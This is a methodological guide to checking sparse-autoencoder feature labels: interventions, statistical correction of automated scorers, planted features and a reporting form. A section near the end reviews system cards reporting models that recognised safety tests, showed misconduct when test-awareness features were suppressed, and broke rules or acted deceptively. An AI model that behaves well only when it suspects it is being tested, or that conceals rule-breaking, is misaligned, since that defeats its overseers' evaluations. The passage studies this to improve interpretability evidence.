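### What an intervention can't settle

**Strong interventions can produce behaviour the model would never show on its own.** Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a feature labelled as related to purchasing. At a KL divergence of 0.5, the model wrote about buying property, and at 1 it repeated the word "purchase". A judge could easily match that text to the label, but it reveals little about what the feature does in normal use. Using the same divergence for every feature doesn't fully solve this, because a feature with a weak effect needs a stronger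 intervention to reach it. It helps to report the activation used alongside the highest activation recorded on ordinary text.

**Other features can compensate.** If removing a feature changes nothing, the label may be wrong, or similar features may supply the same information. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features with similar directions tend to steer about equally well, which suggests that several of them can represent one concept. Removing the similar features together, and then one at a time, can show whether they supply the same information.

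A feature's effect may also be hard to see in the next few tokens. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can change which earlier words the next layer attends to without promoting any recognisable group of tokens. A test based only on a short continuation could miss this effect.

**A person or a model still has to judge whether the change fits the label.** People find this difficult because they have to notice small differences across several texts. The model judge did better than three graduate students on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' matching test. But model judges can be too lenient, as in the personality study by Zhang and colleagues.

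Vague labels add to the problem. Huang and colleagues found "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's neuron labels, including one about "pizza and related food items". If amplifying that neuron made the model write about pasta, the label could pass or fail depending on how the judge read it. When a label predicts particular words, researchers can avoid this by listing those words before the intervention and measuring how much their total probability changes.

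## Dividing the work and reporting the result

A team that has labelled a dictionary (all the features of one SAE) usually checks the labels either to estimate what share of them are sound or to see whether it can rely on a particular one, perhaps as evidence about how the model behaves. Estimating the share takes quick verdicts on a random sample, while relying on one label takes several different tests of that feature.

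### Correcting the scorer's pass rate

Suppose the scorer passes 80% of 16,000 labels. Reviewers then judge a random 200 of them without seeing the scores.

| | People pass | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer passes | 118 | 40 | 158 |
| Scorer rejects | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

The scorer is too lenient, so its 80% pass rate is too high, even though chance could shift that rate by only about 0.6 percentage points with 16,000 labels. In the sample, the scorer passed 158 labels and people passed 124, a difference of 17 percentage points. Subtracting 17 from 80 gives a corrected rate of 63%.

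The general method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Let $f$ be the scorer's verdict on a label (1 for pass, 0 for reject) and $Y$ the reviewers' verdict. With $N$ labels in all and $n$ reviewed, the corrected rate and its 95% interval are

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - Y_i), \qquad \hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

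where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the difference between the two verdicts and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the scorer's. The scorer and reviewers disagree on 46 of the 200 labels, so $\sigma^2_{f-Y} = 0.23 - 0.17^2 = 0.201$, and the result is 63%, give or take 6.2 points.

The reviewers' verdicts alone give 62%, plus or minus 6.7 points, so scoring 16,000 labels reduced the margin of error by only half a point. The correction is estimated from 200 labels, and it is nearly as noisy as the human pass rate (a variance of 0.201, compared with 0.236) because the scorer and reviewers disagree so often. The margin would be half as large if they disagreed on only about 6% of labels.

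A bad scorer is worse than none. If this one had passed the same number of labels at random, it would have disagreed with the reviewers on about 86 of the 200, and the interval would have been 8.8 points either way. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a weight that sets how much the scorer counts, from not at all to fully, depending on how good its predictions are. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the best weight gives almost the same answer as a simple average. People passed 75% of the labels that the scorer passed (118 of 158) and 14% of those it rejected (6 of 42). Weighting these by the scorer's 80% and 20% gives

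$$0.80 \times 0.747 + 0.20 \times 0.143 = 0.626$$

or 63%, plus or minus 5.8 points. To get within 3 points, a team would need about 1,000 reviews without the scorer and 750 with it. At two minutes per review, that saves about eight hours. I.e. the scorer is a modest help in estimating the average, and much more useful for sorting labels into a group that is 75% sound and a group that is 14% sound.

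The method is valid however accurate the scorer is, but it needs a random sample from the same dictionary and a scorer that nobody has adjusted using that sample. If a team chooses the pass mark that best fits these 200 ratings, it has to collect 200 new ones before correcting the pass rate. The 17-point correction does not apply to another SAE or a different explainer. If several people rate each label, the team needs one verdict per label. It can pool the ratings or have the raters discuss disagreements until they agree, as the psychologists did for Zhang and colleagues.

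The percentage of sound labels also depends on whether unlabeled features are counted. Some features never get a label because too few passages activate them. When van der Ben and colleagues required exactly ten activating examples per feature, they lost 51% of the features in their Apertus-8B sample. If that happened here and 63% of the labels were sound, only about 31% of all the features would have a sound label.

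### Why reviewers should see rejected labels

Having people review some of the rejected labels is useful, even though nobody plans to use those labels. In the example, reviewing only the labels that scored well would reveal the 40 that the scorer wrongly passed but none of the six that it wrongly rejected. Those six represent roughly 460 sound labels among the 3,200 rejected ones, although the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about 200 to 900. If the rejected labels are mostly of one kind, such as labels with several qualifications, the team would consistently discard the same kind of feature without knowing it.

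Reviewing 100 passed and 100 rejected labels would measure these misses better. It would slightly widen the margin of error for the whole dictionary, from 5.8 points either way to 7.0, which seems acceptable if the team intends to throw the rejected labels away.

Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues (2025), in *SFAL*, sampled across the whole range of scores for a similar reason. They were testing a score that needs no language model as scorer and checks whether features with similar labels also tend to be active in the same text. Four experts rated labels for 100 features from 1 to 4. Fuzzing scores for the same models were bunched near the top, and Mercorio and colleagues describe them as potentially over-optimistic. The fuzzing scores' Spearman correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.56 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.60 for Llama 3.1 8B. The new score did slightly better on Gemma and no better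 on Llama, with some variation depending on the model that compared the labels. However, the experts saw only top activating examples, so the correlations don't show whether either score can detect a label that is too broad.

### Planting features with known meanings

The corrected 63% is the share of labels that reviewers would pass. It equals the share that are right only if reviewers' mistakes happen to cancel out. A team can measure those mistakes by planting features whose meaning it already knows among the unknown ones, some with a right label and some with a wrong one. If reviewers pass a share $r$ of the right planted labels, a share $w$ of the wrong ones and a share $q$ of the ordinary labels, the share of ordinary labels that are right is about

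$$p = \frac{q - w}{r - w}$$

Suppose reviewers pass 18 of 20 right labels and 4 of 20 wrong ones. Then $p = (0.63 - 0.20)/(0.90 - 0.20) = 0.61$. But 4 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 6% to 44%, and if $w$ were 0.40, $p$ would be only 0.46. Twenty planted features are enough to identify a careless reviewer but too few to adjust the pass rate with confidence.

The wrong labels must also resemble the mistakes that occur in real labels. For a feature about spiders, "insects and spiders" is a better test than "football", which anyone can reject.

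**Synthetic functions.** *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 small functions that can serve as known features. Of these, 140 respond to words on one topic, such as road transport, and 60 respond to either of two topics. Others look up facts but have an exception. For example, one gives a country's capital unless the country is in South America. A language model, Vicuna-13B, produces the topic functions' outputs by rating how strongly a word is associated with the topic. The ratings averaged 0.85 for words that people had chosen for the right topic and 0.08 for words for other topics, so the functions are slightly noisy, as real features are. To plant one, a team would show its outputs in the same format as a real feature's activations.

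Schwettmann and colleagues graded descriptions by having another language model pick which of three examples fit the description. They found that this distinguished "transportation" from "road transportation" better than having a model judge whether two descriptions agreed. For functions with an exception, two of the ten test items came from the exceptional region. A description that left out the exception could still score eight out of ten, which would meet a pass mark of 80%. Planting exceptions is a good way to test a scorer for this weakness.

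The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately and tended to miss small exceptions. That figure is three years old and means little for current agents, but one of the reasons for failure may still apply. On its own, the agent started with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function for arachnids. Its success rate on topic functions rose from 0.56 to 0.89 when it started from a list that included two relevant words.

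In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested real SAE features from the image models CLIP and DINOv2, using bird photographs that people had already annotated for attributes such as breast pattern. For each attribute, a program picked up to three features that together were active on the right photographs. The researchers then used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matched features responded.

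Their score is the change in how often the added attribute's features are active, minus the change for the removed attribute's features. If the features for "spotted" go from being active in 10% of images to 60%, and those for "solid" go from 70% to 30%, the score is $0.5 - (-0.4) = 0.9$. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero.

The edits matter because a feature can match an annotation for the wrong reason, such as a background that often appears with spotted birds. For one type of SAE, larger dictionaries matched the bird annotations better but responded less well to the edits. Klotz and colleagues were comparing SAEs, not testing labels, but features that pass both tests would be good ones to plant. The answer key would still be only as reliable as the annotations. It would be slightly wrong, for example, if annotators recorded "spotted breast" but the feature responds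 to spots anywhere on the bird.

### Deciding whether to rely on one label

For a single label, it makes sense to start with cheap tests and stop as soon as one fails.

| Test | What to do | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Score the label and 19 labels from other features on the same items | Another label does about as well |
| Near misses | Collect 60 passages that fit the label and 60 similar ones that don't, then record the activations | The feature is inactive on many that fit, or active on many that don't |
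| Blinded review | Have people use the label to predict activations on fresh passages from another source, with a decoy label for comparison | People do no better with the real label than with the decoy |
| Intervention | Remove and amplify the feature, and do the same to control features | The effect is no larger than the controls', or doesn't match the label |

The controls cost about 12 cents at Paulo and colleagues' price for detection with Llama 70B. A label unrelated to the feature would rank first out of 20 only 5% of the time. If a rule can answer the items without using the explanation, the items need rebuilding, and the label hasn't failed yet.

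Near misses come next because they reveal the most common fault, a label that is slightly too broad, and the model's activations determine the result. It is best to collect the passages before looking at the activations. If the feature is active on all 60 passages that fit the label, the true failure rate is probably below 5%. A failure is usually a reason to revise the label rather than abandon the feature.

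The team needs to test each revised label on new passages and should record how many labels it tries. If a wrong label has a 10% chance of passing, a team that tries ten wrong labels has a 65% chance that at least one will pass.

The blinded review takes the most human time, so the team should reserve it for labels that have passed both earlier tests. The reviewers shouldn't know the automated score, which label is the decoy, or what the team hopes to conclude. If they do badly with a label that passed the near-miss test, the wording may be too vague for people to apply, or the feature may behave differently in the new source of text. Comparing the recorded activations in the two sources would show which explanation is right.

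The team needs to run an intervention only if it wants to claim something about the model's output. A label that fails this test but passes the others can still be a good description of what activates the feature. Intervening at a single high strength gives weak evidence, so it helps to use several strengths. Zhang and colleagues varied the strength from strong suppression to strong amplification, and kept a feature only if the personality trait in the model's writing shifted steadily with the strength.

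### How Anthropic used labels as evidence

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company relied on particular feature labels to investigate whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and looked for features that were more active in the final model than at an early stage of post-training. The features that increased most on the test scenarios included those labelled "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities" and "Machine-generated text".

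A language model wrote most of the labels in the analysis, and people relabelled the most important features, including these three, based on the passages that activated each feature and the output tokens it promoted most. The "Fake or suspicious content" feature, for instance, was active on false statements and invented terms, and it promoted "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Anthropic doesn't mention automated scores, near misses or blinded reviewers in its account of the labelling.

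The researchers then suppressed ten features and four directions they had found by comparing pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". On 100 scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the unmodified model remarked that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions reduced these remarks, and suppressing some of them also led to misconduct, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength reduced the remarks less and produced no misconduct. In a second set of tests, misconduct rose from zero to a few percent, and in a third it stayed at zero.

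This is fairly strong evidence that some of these directions affect how the model behaves in the tests, but weaker evidence that the features represent awareness of being tested. A feature for suspicious content could be responding to the contrived emails in a scenario, and suppressing it could make the model less wary of anything dubious. Anthropic acknowledges that the directions might mix awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, though it considers this less likely given what the features respond to. It also chose the suppression strength by trial and error.

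Adding near misses, such as genuine reports of fraud and realistic tests with nothing suspicious in them, would have helped. So would a stricter control, because random features are probably inactive on most of these prompts. Unrelated features that are just as active on them would be a fairer comparison.

Anthropic still uses this kind of evidence. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active while early versions of that model broke rules. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model was aware of its deception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 draws a similar conclusion about reckless actions from analysis of the model's internals. Such conclusions depend heavily on what the features respond to. If a "concealment" feature is also active when the model merely reads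 about someone hiding something, its activity during rule-breaking is much weaker evidence that the model knew it was being deceptive.

### A one-page report form

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for reporting automated scores: the source of the text, how the researchers sampled examples, the number of random draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. Chen would add the score of the best rule that uses no explanation, measured on the same items, and, for simulation, the part of the score that comes from within passages. Neither list covers human review or interventions. The checklist also omits the scorer and the non-activating examples, both of which can change a score considerably.

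The form below combines these items, filled in with invented figures for the made-up measurement feature. The last three rows are for a claim about the whole dictionary.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature, and why the team chose it | Feature 4127 of a 16,384-feature SAE, layer 12; chosen because it was active on recipe prompts |
| Label, and the activations it covers | "Units of length, weight and volume"; activations of about 7 and above |
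| Labels tried and rejected | "Units of measurement": inactive on 41 of 60 passages that fit, mostly about time and temperature |
| Explainer and scorer | Names, versions and prompts of both models |
| Text | 10 million tokens of web text for writing and scoring; news articles for the human review |
| Examples | 40 from the whole activation range for writing; 100 others for scoring, with 100 random non-activating passages |
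| Automated score | Detection 0.93 on average; 0.91 to 0.95 over five random draws |
| Stability | ICC 0.62 across 200 features scored in the same way (0.5 is the usual minimum) |
| Controls | Best of 19 other labels 0.58; best explanation-free rule 0.50 |
| Near misses | Active on 56 of 60 passages that fit, and on 3 of 60 similar passages that don't |
| Human review | Three people, blinded, 60 new passages each: 51, 52 and 54 right with this label; 29 to 33 right with a decoy |
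| Intervention | Over 20 prompts, removing the feature cut the probability of "long", "wide" or "thick" from 0.60 to 0.35; removing a control feature cut it to 0.58 |
| What the evidence supports | Strong activations mark these units in web and news text, and the feature helps the model name a dimension |
| What remains untested | Weak activations, other languages, and whether the feature makes the model write units |
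| Dictionary: features with a label | 16,000 of 16,384; the rest had too few activating examples |
| Dictionary: pass rate | Scorer 80%; random sample of 200: both pass 118, scorer only 40, people only 6, neither 36; corrected rate 63%, plus or minus 6 points |
| Dictionary: planted features | Reviewers passed 18 of 20 right labels and 4 of 20 wrong ones |
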